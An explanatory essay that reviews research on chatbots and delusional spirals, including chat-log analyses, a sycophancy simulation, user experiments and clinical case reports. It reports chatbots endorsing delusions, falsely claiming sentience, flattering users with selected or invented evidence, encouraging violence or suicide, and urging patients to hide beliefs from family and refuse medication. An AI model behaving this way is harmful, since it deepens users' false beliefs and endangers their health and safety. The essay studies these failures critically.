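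The chatbots endorsed delusional ideas in 29.4% of their messages, and the users in 15.5% of theirs. Chatbot replies tend to be longer, which leaves more room for a delusional sentence, and the percentages don't record who said something first, so the gap doesn't establish that the chatbots were leading. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examine who led by modelling how each side's messages influence the other's over time.

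### What came after a romantic message

Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim to be sentient.

These multiples apply to odds, so the probabilities rise by smaller multiples. Suppose the chatbot normally claimed sentience in a third of all three-message stretches. The odds would be 1 to 2, and multiplying them by 3.9 would roughly double the probability to about two-thirds, which is still a substantial difference.

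The figures also don't show that the user's message caused the reply. They are compared with the logs as a whole, which include long discussions of physics in which nobody mentioned love. Once a conversation has become romantic, the next few messages are likely to be romantic too, whether the user or the chatbot started it. Users were less likely than usual to express a delusion just after a romantic message. This may be partly because there were two groups of users, as Moore and colleagues noticed: people who made fantastical discoveries with a chatbot they saw as a friend, and people who had a romance with it.

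The March text reports romantic messages from all 19 users in one passage and from 15 in another, and the later summary gives 15. The two numbers may reflect different thresholds, since 15 users had at least five such messages. The higher threshold is safer because the model could easily have flagged a single message by mistake.

### Longer conversations

The researchers then asked which codes went with longer conversations. For each message, they counted the messages that followed, adjusting for how far into the conversation it came. Conversations went on for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Claims of sentience, of abilities the chatbot lacked and of grand significance also went with longer conversations, although the size of these effects is unclear from the paper.

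This finding shows only that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. It would look the same if they had no effect on length, so it doesn't show that romance keeps people talking. The analysis adjusts for how far through the conversation a message comes, so a longer remainder just means a longer conversation. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has about 500 more to come, compared with about ten for one halfway through a 20-message conversation.

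Other explanations are possible. A lonely person might both talk for hours and hope for affection. A long conversation also has more time to become intimate, and the accumulated text can lead the chatbot further into a role. The analysis accounted for the similarity between one person's messages only when calculating margins of error. It did not compare each person's romantic conversations with their other ones, so differences between people could explain much of the result.

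Moore and colleagues accept that these topics could be a cause or a result of heavy use, and they call for studies that could establish causes. Moore told Harrison Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals. His data support only the weaker claim, that chatbots seem to play a role.

### When users wrote about suicide or violence

The most alarming findings are based on the fewest messages. The researchers read every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. They then tallied the chatbot's responses in the next few messages.

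| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act or, for suicide, referred the user to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

In one case, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him. The chatbot went well beyond agreeing that she had died, since it introduced the idea of resurrecting her and approved of the violence.

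The March text also gives a conflicting figure of 17% for how often the chatbots encouraged violence. The later summary keeps 33.3% and gives 16.7% for how often they discouraged it, so the 17% may be the discouragement figure reported in the wrong place.

Even the corrected percentages are uncertain. The researchers checked all of the users' flagged messages by hand, but only some of the chatbots' replies. In that smaller check, a majority of the human reviewers agreed with the model on only three of the ten messages it had flagged as facilitating violence, and three of the ten it had flagged as discouraging it. Only two participants wrote five or more violent messages, and only three wrote five or more suicidal ones. The AI girlfriend example shows that a chatbot can respond disastrously, but how often the chatbots did so is much less certain.

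Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal or violent thoughts, and acknowledging the feelings behind them, can help patients, so the first row of the table should not count against the chatbots. The chatbots failed when they acknowledged the feelings but then left the plan unchallenged or improved on it.

### Which codes separate support from complicity?

The study did not compare these logs with those of similar people who used chatbots heavily and came to no harm. If chatbots affirm 65% of the time with everybody, affirmation doesn't help identify who is in danger. Moore and colleagues state that their inventory describes what happened to these participants and can't be used to classify a conversation as delusional. They add that several of the codes also occur in ordinary conversations.

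A later experiment on the same logs provides some indirect evidence that warmth and attentiveness are poor signs of complicity. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) chose passages in which the original chatbot had clearly shown one of the behaviours, and had newer models write their own replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still affirmed the user in 61.7% of its replies and gave a reflective summary in 30.0%, but it endorsed the delusion in only 1.2%, compared with 85.4% for the original chatbot.

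Beyond this, the codes have to be judged on what they mean. Endorsement and the dismissal of counter-evidence should best distinguish complicity from support, because good support requires neither. They also match the earlier tests about certainty and counter-evidence. A claim of unique connection nearly matches the test of whether the chatbot sets the patient against people who doubt the belief, particularly if the chatbot contrasts itself with a sister or a doctor. Claims of abilities the chatbot lacks are false by definition, and they matter most when the belief depends on them, as it did for the participant who was waiting for a new AI system.

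When a chatbot tells a user that an idea has grand significance, the meaning depends more on context, because some ideas are valuable and a teacher may say so too. Such praise becomes a warning sign when it far exceeds anything the user has shown, or when it turns a private idea into a mission. A chatbot's claims to be sentient are easy to spot but ambiguous, since a user can enjoy its declarations of love without believing them. These claims are central when the delusion is about the chatbot itself, but may be irrelevant when a man is afraid of his neighbours.

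Reflective summary and positive affirmation don't by themselves show whether a chatbot is supporting a patient or complicit in a false belief, because therapists also summarise what patients tell them, and patients need encouragement. Acknowledging the feelings behind a suicidal thought doesn't show this either. A prediction that other people will be kind or impressed may also be innocent, depending on who those people are and whether there is reason to expect it.

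The inventory's 28 codes also don't record whether the chatbot added anything new to the user's belief, which is where co-construction begins. The endorsement code applies equally to a chatbot that repeats a user's theory and one that invents the theory. In one log, the user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality. The chatbot created a new framework for physics and named it "Stillness Wave Theory", and the two then developed it together. Finding such contributions requires reading the log in order and checking whether each new idea appeared first in the user's messages or the chatbot's.

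## Does the chatbot change the belief or only echo it?

Even if a chat log shows that the chatbot came up with "Stillness Wave Theory", we can't tell from it what the user would have believed without the chatbot. Someone developing a grandiose delusion might have found a theory of everything in a library book instead. Researchers disagree about whether the chatbot caused a change in the belief.

### Two accounts of the same conversation

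On the feedback account, the patient and the chatbot strengthen each other. One version is Dohnány and colleagues' "technological folie à deux". In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) propose another, the "delusional feedback loop", which has four components: an underlying vulnerability, exposure to a chatbot, validation of the distorted belief, and reinforcement through repeated conversations. They base it on 35 publications but call it a hypothesis, because the cases show only that chatbot use and symptoms occurred around the same time.

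On the echo account, the delusion would have developed in much the same way without the chatbot, which only supplied material for it. Mehta and colleagues point out that radio and television have long shaped what delusions are about without necessarily causing them. Abesadze and colleagues' review gives this view some support, because many of the people in it had a psychiatric history, used drugs or had gone without sleep, and any of these can contribute to psychosis without a chatbot. Heavy chatbot use may even be a symptom, since people who are becoming manic sleep less and talk more, and a chatbot is available at night when other people may not be.

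Torous points out that a chatbot, unlike a television, talks back. This weakens the comparison with broadcasting but doesn't refute the view that the chatbot only echoes the belief. Defenders of that view can accept that the chatbot answered the patient, and even that it endorsed the delusion, because they claim that a different answer would have made no difference. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting the patient, the obvious alternative, often doesn't work either.

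### Four pathways of influence

Mehta and colleagues tried to separate the two accounts statistically, using the logs of the same 19 people. The figures here come from the revised version of their analysis, which was first released in April 2026. A language model had labelled 27,677 of the users' messages and 59,822 of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers' statistical model treats every such message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely. The push can travel along four pathways:

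- from chatbot to human, which they call belief reinforcement;
- from human to chatbot, or belief mirroring;
- from the human's earlier messages to the human's later ones, or belief entrenchment;
- from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones, or self-consistency maintenance.

For each pathway, the model keeps a running total called the latent influence. It is "latent" because nobody observes it, and the researchers have to infer it from the labels. Before each new message from a speaker, the model adds one to the total for every delusional message that has arrived along that pathway since the speaker's last turn. It then shrinks the total by a fixed proportion, so that old messages matter less and less. This is exponential decay:

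new total = e^(−λ) × (old total + new delusional messages)

A larger λ means faster decay. Finally, the model multiplies the total by a coefficient, β, which measures how strong the pathway is. For a message from the user, the calculation is:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β × (total from the chatbot) + β × (total from the user's own messages)

Each pathway has its own β and λ. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. All the totals reset to zero when a new conversation starts.

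The table gives Mehta and colleagues' estimates, averaged across participants. A "turn" is one message from the speaker being influenced. The last three columns show the effect, in log-odds, of a single delusional message on that speaker's next three messages.

| Pathway | Coefficient | Half-life in turns | 1st turn | 2nd turn | 3rd turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
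| Chatbot to human | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Human to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The coefficient of 5.68 never applies in full, because the effect has already decayed by the next reply. With a λ of 1.51, only 22% of it remains by then, or 1.25. For a typical participant, a delusional message from the user therefore raises the chance that the chatbot's next message is delusional from about 7% to about 21%. In the other direction, a delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to about 8%.

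The chatbot's influence on the human overtakes the human's influence on the chatbot at the third turn, but by then both are almost gone. The chatbot's effect of 0.09 raises the odds by about 10%, and the human's effect of 0.06 raises them by about 6%. Mehta and colleagues describe the human's influence as strong but short-lived and the chatbot's as longer-lasting. The chatbot's influence does have the longer half-life, but at 0.81 turns it is still short. Summed over all later turns, a single delusional message from the human has a larger effect than one from the chatbot, about 1.6 compared with 0.9.

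Yet when the researchers calculated the influence present at each point in the real conversations, the chatbot's average influence on the human was higher than the human's on the chatbot (0.38 versus 0.24), though the margins of error overlap. The main reason is probably that the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages as the users did, so a new one often arrived before the influence of the last had faded.

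The strongest pathway by far was the chatbot's influence on itself, which averaged 1.09. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their own earlier messages had multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven. Once this influence had built up, it tended to stay high for around 17 of the chatbot's turns, compared with four for the human's influence on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after a push. This fits how chatbots work, since every reply depends on the whole conversation so far. It also suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot that merely agreed with the user would drop the delusion as soon as the user did.

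### Does better prediction show cause?

To test the echo account, Mehta and colleagues refitted their model without the chatbot-to-human pathway. In this reduced version, the chatbot can still mirror the user, but only the user's earlier messages affect what the user writes next. The full version fitted the data much better in a likelihood-ratio test. The test statistic was 2988.49 with 3 degrees of freedom, one for each quantity removed: the pathway's average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its rate of decay. If the pathway had no effect, the statistic would exceed about 16 only once in a thousand tries.

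Chance therefore can't explain the result. But the statistic grows with both the amount of data and the strength of the influence, so with about 181,000 user messages, even a modest influence would produce a very large number.

The result shows that the chatbot's messages add information about what the user will write next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages provide. It does not show that they change what the user believes. This kind of evidence is named after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if it improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Real causes usually pass this test, but so do many things that are not causes. For example, a falling barometer helps predict a storm but does not cause it.

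A chatbot that only echoed its user could also pass the test. Suppose a man's conviction grows over an evening for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. His messages show this in ways that a yes-or-no label misses, but the chatbot responds to his full text, so its reply reflects the change. The reply would then help to predict his next message even if he never read it. The labels are noisy enough for this to matter. When the language model labelled a user's message as delusional, the majority of human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats the labels as free of error.

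The labelling itself could also have created a link. The language model was given the three preceding messages along with the one it was labelling, so a user who wrote only "yes, exactly" might have been counted as endorsing a delusion because of what the chatbot had just written. The two labels would then be linked even if the user's belief had not changed.

Even perfect labels would show only what people wrote, not how sure they were. A patient may write about the neighbours more often because the chatbot keeps asking about them, with no change in conviction. The analysis also leaves out the chatbots' refusals and corrections, so it can't show whether disagreement would have helped. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and confine their findings to the 19 people they studied. They say the best evidence would come from an experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour, but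 running one would be unethical because it could mean deliberately reinforcing someone's delusion.

### A perfectly rational user

Researchers can avoid the ethical problem by simulating the user. They can then also test the common assumption that anyone a chatbot leads into a false belief must already have been reasoning badly. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (February 2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a user who makes no reasoning errors. She follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

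In their example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The vaccines are in fact safe, and she starts at 50%. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so six times out of ten.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a three-in-five chance of pointing towards the truth and a two-in-five chance of pointing away from it.
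3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot chooses at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. She revises her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A headline that suggests danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, one such headline raises her confidence that vaccines are dangerous to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. Once she has heard 12 more headlines suggesting danger than safety, she is over 99% sure of this false belief, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral. As her confidence grows, she becomes more likely to voice the belief in the next round, and the sycophantic chatbot then confirms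 it again.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. With a fully sycophantic one, they happened half the time. Its replies contained no information about vaccines, so the user drifted towards whichever opinion she had voiced early on. Even when 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. The researchers also tried a chatbot that made up evidence at random. It caused some spirals, but always fewer than a chatbot that made up evidence the user wanted to hear, so agreeing with the user added to the harm done by false evidence.

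They then tested two remedies. One, stopping the chatbot from inventing anything, made spirals less common. Spirals still became more frequent as sycophancy increased, and the rise was again significant once sycophancy reached 10%, because the chatbot could still choose which true headline to report. When the user voices the false belief, at least one of the two genuine headlines supports it 64% of the time, but an impartial chatbot would pick a supporting headline only 40% of the time.

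The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that she worked out how sycophantic it was from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to discount it. With both remedies, spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot whenever at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. A warned user was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than to one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

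It is uncertain how sycophantic real chatbots are on this scale. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate 50% to 70%, based on Fanous and colleagues' study of medical and mathematical questions. But that study also counted cases in which the chatbot gave way to a user who was right, as Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The chatbots switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of the study's cases, a more relevant figure that Batista and Griffiths (2026) quote in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Even this rate would cause some extra spirals in the simulation.

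The simulation shows that sycophancy alone can make someone who reasons soundly certain of something false. When Chandra and colleagues write that sycophancy "causes" spirals, they mean that switching it on and off changes the outcome in their model. Their simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot and has no doctor or sister to ask. Her most important difference from a deluded patient is that she still responds to conflicting evidence. Twelve reports of safety would lower her confidence in the false belief from 99% back to 50%. The model may explain how a person becomes sure of something false, but not why the belief then becomes fixed.

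### Experiments on ordinary users

Several groups have randomly assigned real people to chatbots that differ in sycophancy. Random assignment lets these experiments show cause and effect, which the logs can't.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another sequence. A person who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged but has learned nothing. The chatbot can have this effect without saying anything false, like the truthful sycophant in the simulation.

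Only 5.9% of participants who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, although their confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. A chatbot told to confirm their guesses had about the same effect. When the chatbot instead gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. Most of the difference in confidence therefore comes from people who saw surprising examples and began to doubt their guess. People who used the ordinary chatbot didn't have that experience, so most of them remained sure of a wrong answer. But the task was an abstract puzzle that took about five minutes, and the study had no group without a chatbot.

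*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, on opinions that people care about. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, a second with one instructed to question it, and a third with an ordinary chatbot. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

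The effects were small. According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the questioning one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The ordinary chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Their third experiment is the most useful for telling support from complicity, because it separated validation from facts. The chatbots agreed or disagreed with participants, either with or without offering facts. Agreement made attitudes more extreme than disagreement did, but only when the chatbot also supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Aquilina and colleagues' finding, from simulated patients, that warmth did less harm than accepting the user's premises. Participants also considered the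 validating chatbot unbiased and the disagreeing one highly biased, which would have made it hard for them to correct for the one-sided facts.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a situation closer to the personal matters people bring to chatbots. They had 800 people recall a real quarrel and discuss it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point (roughly 25%) more "in the right" than the others and were half a point (about 10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

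In two further experiments, another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The sycophantic reply made them feel more in the right by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. It made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer in their preprint as a possible explanation of the effect.

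However, all three experiments compared sycophantic replies with ones that didn't take the participant's side, and none included a group that thought about the quarrel without a chatbot. Some of the gap may therefore come from non-sycophantic replies making people doubt themselves, rather than from sycophantic replies making them more certain.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing group. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning and then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet compared with no chatbot, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22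 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for a prediction, 82.3% expected it to push people further apart.

Their explanation is that even a biased adviser mentions things people have overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. When they made it more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank until the result was indistinguishable from having no chatbot. So sycophancy did influence people's choices, but useful information outweighed it. The ordinary chatbot moderated people's decisions but also left them more confident that they had decided well, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others.

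The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. More sycophantic replies tend to leave people more certain, or closer to where they started, than less sycophantic ones. Other comparisons tested an ordinary chatbot with no instructions to flatter. Rathje and colleagues compared it with a chatbot conversation about pets, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no chatbot. Neither group found that it made people significantly more extreme on average.

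### From ordinary users to patients

None of these experiments set out to study people with psychosis, and none measured delusions. The participants mostly had one short conversation, whereas the longest conversation in the Stanford logs had more than 5,000 messages. We also don't know how long the effects lasted. An average rise of four points in certainty could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people shifted a lot, and the second would worry a psychiatrist much more.

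Sycophancy could affect patients more strongly than it affects volunteers. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have benefited from considerations they had overlooked, but a person with a delusion tends to discount whatever doesn't fit it. In a long conversation, the chatbot may also stop raising such considerations, if its own earlier messages influence it as much as Mehta and colleagues' analysis suggests. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues argue that anyone may be susceptible, because the effect barely depended on personality or attitudes to AI, but they measured how right people felt about a quarrel rather than how firmly they held a delusion.

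The effect on patients could also be weaker. A man who is already 99% sure that his neighbours are signalling cannot become much surer. If his conviction comes from an illness that makes ordinary events feel significant, it may not depend much on what anyone tells him, which would explain why contradicting patients so often fails.

The echo account may be right about why a patient fell ill and still be wrong about what happened next. The experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot's replies sometimes affect how sure people are of their beliefs, but none shows that a chatbot can cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. The evidence for the amplifier role is therefore better than for the catalyst role, though still indirect. A chatbot can also do serious harm without starting an illness. For example, a woman whose paranoia would have returned anyway might have stayed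 on her medication if the chatbot hadn't agreed that the tablets were part of a plot against her.

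## What signs appear in the patient?

The Stanford logs came without medical records, so they don't show how the participants slept, what they told their families or whether they accepted treatment. Press reports seldom provide this information either. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Only four articles mentioned any explanation other than the chatbot, and 38 gave no clear information about the person's psychiatric history. Case reports by doctors are more useful here because somebody examined the patient, asked about drugs and usually spoke to the family. Few exist so far, and the doctors also read the chat log in only some of them.

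### A man who asked if he had "completed life"

One of the most detailed accounts is *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, by Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin. It describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department with his partner and a friend. About a week earlier, he had taken a large amount of psilocybin (the drug in "magic mushrooms") along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in six nights. He was elated, talked fast and was unusually friendly with strangers. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that it should be studied because of its link with AI.

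He had also been having long, intense conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". He later gave his doctors a log that starts after he took the drugs and ends while he was waiting in the emergency department. Early on, he asked how magic mushrooms could "unleash" his potential. The chatbot mostly described the benefits and only briefly cautioned him about the risks. He then wrote that he would leave his job for a career in music, that recordings of his thoughts could make him rich and famous, and that he might be in danger if his message spread around the world. When he asked whether he had "completed life", the chatbot replied, "you've completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it told him, "You're not lost in delusion".

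The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. It also treated the parallel universe as a figure of speech for a change in his perception. But most of this caution was about what he should do next and did not challenge his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening. Even its practical advice was inconsistent, because it also suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations.

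Towards the end of the log, probably from the hospital, he asked what mania was and why he was there. The chatbot wrote, "Mania usually comes with a loss of insight", and treated his question as a sign that he still had it. His doctors found that he recognised little wrong with himself apart from insomnia. His doubt could have been the start of some reality testing, but the chatbot used it as an argument against the diagnosis. It also told him that other people could mistake an awakening for mania because they lacked the full context. When he asked if its answers were correct, it assured him they were and appealed to neuroscience. The log meets each of the five tests of co-construction at least once.

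The doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, but he refused it, saying the chatbot's advice had influenced him. They judged that he lacked the capacity to decide about admission and detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. He later spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private unit. He arrived mildly manic and stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice, but he continued to recover. He came to describe the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

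Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The man was also short of sleep, stressed at work and in debt from gambling. His recovery doesn't show which factor was responsible, because he stopped taking drugs, began to sleep, received medication and therapy, and lost access to ChatGPT at about the same time. There is much better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment, since he gave its advice as a reason for refusing the tablets.

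### A woman looking for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of mania or psychosis. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never used a chatbot, but she had worked with language models, and she developed false beliefs despite understanding well how the models function.

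She started using GPT-4o after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but others were about her brother, a software engineer. He had been dead for three years, and she wondered if he had made an AI version of himself for her to discover. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him, pressed it to "unlock" more information and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that emerging "digital resurrection tools" would let her build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

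The patient herself introduced the magical realism and the idea that her brother had left something for her to find. The chatbot brought up the resurrection tools and reassured her about her sanity. Its warnings were accurate, but they ruled out only a copy of his whole mind, so she could accept them and still believe that he had left a digital persona she could talk to.

Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the methylphenidate and tried several antipsychotics. After seven days she went home free of delusions.

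Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and used it for therapy and for long conversations about whether a man liked her. ChatGPT was by then running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first stay in hospital, when she had again lost sleep because of air travel, the belief about her brother returned. This time she also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She recovered in hospital within three days, on the same antipsychotic that had worked before.

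Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the relapse is evidence against the chatbot being a cause, because the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The patient was short of sleep and taking a stimulant both times. But a belief may return more easily than it first forms, so the relapse doesn't show whether she would have come to believe it without the chatbot's help. From the first log, Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot clearly helped the delusion to form. An interviewee in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* raises the possibility that such patients would have fallen ill anyway, but that the chatbot made their illness start sooner or become more severe.

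### Four more patients

The strongest evidence that a chatbot made someone ill comes from the case of a Danish student in his twenties. He took no drugs, and neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness. But he was under strain because he was finishing a master's thesis, several relatives were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. About three months before his admission, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He found the result so perceptive that he began writing to the chatbot intensively.

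Over about four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and the chatbot called "the Herd". He thought he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. The chatbot validated these ideas, connected them to events in the news and urged him to keep them secret from people who didn't understand him. He spent two days roaming the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave, and then contacted several politicians.

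When his family brought him to hospital, he mentioned that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody pursued this. He kept using it on the ward. Months later his psychiatrist read the full log and diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. By then the man had recovered without taking the antipsychotic he had been given on discharge. He is sure that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. They may be right, but mania can begin without drugs or a family history, and no one can know whether he would have fallen ill anyway.

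The other three cases are harder to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time she reached hospital, she had not slept for a week, had grandiose delusions and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. But she had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, had a family history of mood disorder and probably had a viral infection. She was later diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

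*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old freelancer who worked increasingly long hours with AI and slept very little. He called the police from a hotel because he thought "unseen forces" were targeting him for this work. He had previously become psychotic after using drugs, and was now taking cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone. The paper quotes none of his exchanges with a chatbot, so we don't know what it told him. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes the last patient, a 19-year-old who became secretive and skipped doses of his antipsychotic with the encouragement of a chatbot he called Noah.

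### What the six cases have in common

The table shows how many of the six case reports describe each sign. The counts are minimums, since a doctor may not have asked about a sign or thought it worth recording. Nobody has validated these signs as a test.

| Kind | Sign | Cases (of 6) | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the patient holds the belief | Conviction grows over the weeks or hours of chatbot use | 3 | Mania or psychosis that is developing anyway |
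| | The patient uses the chatbot's phrases | 2 | The chatbot copied the patient, or both used a common expression |
| How the patient defends it | The patient cites the chatbot as a witness or authority | 2 | A habit of looking things up, or a delusion that absorbs any available source |
| Relations | Secrecy, or turning away from family and clinicians | 4 | Suspicion, earlier loneliness, or fear of being detained |
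| Behaviour | Very long or night-time sessions | 6 | Mania, insomnia or loneliness |
| | Lost sleep | 4 | Mania, stimulants, night work or travel |
| | Contacting officials or other authorities | 2 | Mania or fear |
| Treatment | Refusing medical advice on the chatbot's word | 2 | Poor insight, or dislike of the medication |

Mania is the most important rival explanation because it can explain many signs at once, including the lost sleep, the long conversations, the sense of a special mission and the refusal of treatment. Doctors diagnosed mania or bipolar disorder in three of the six patients and considered bipolar disorder in Ms. A. Drugs or stimulants may have contributed in several cases, including hers.

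In a larger group, no single illness explained every patient's signs. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 patients, found by searching the records of an American medical centre, in whom chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis. Seven had bipolar disorder, seven had schizophrenia and eight had an unspecified psychosis. Only one had a main diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis, although some of the others may have used drugs too.

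### Conviction and borrowed words

Ms. A, the Danish student and the man who took mushrooms all became surer of their beliefs, or extended them, while using the chatbot. Their doctors had no ratings of how sure the patients were before and after a conversation, so they had to infer the rise in conviction from the log and what the patient and family remembered. A developing manic episode could cause the same rise.

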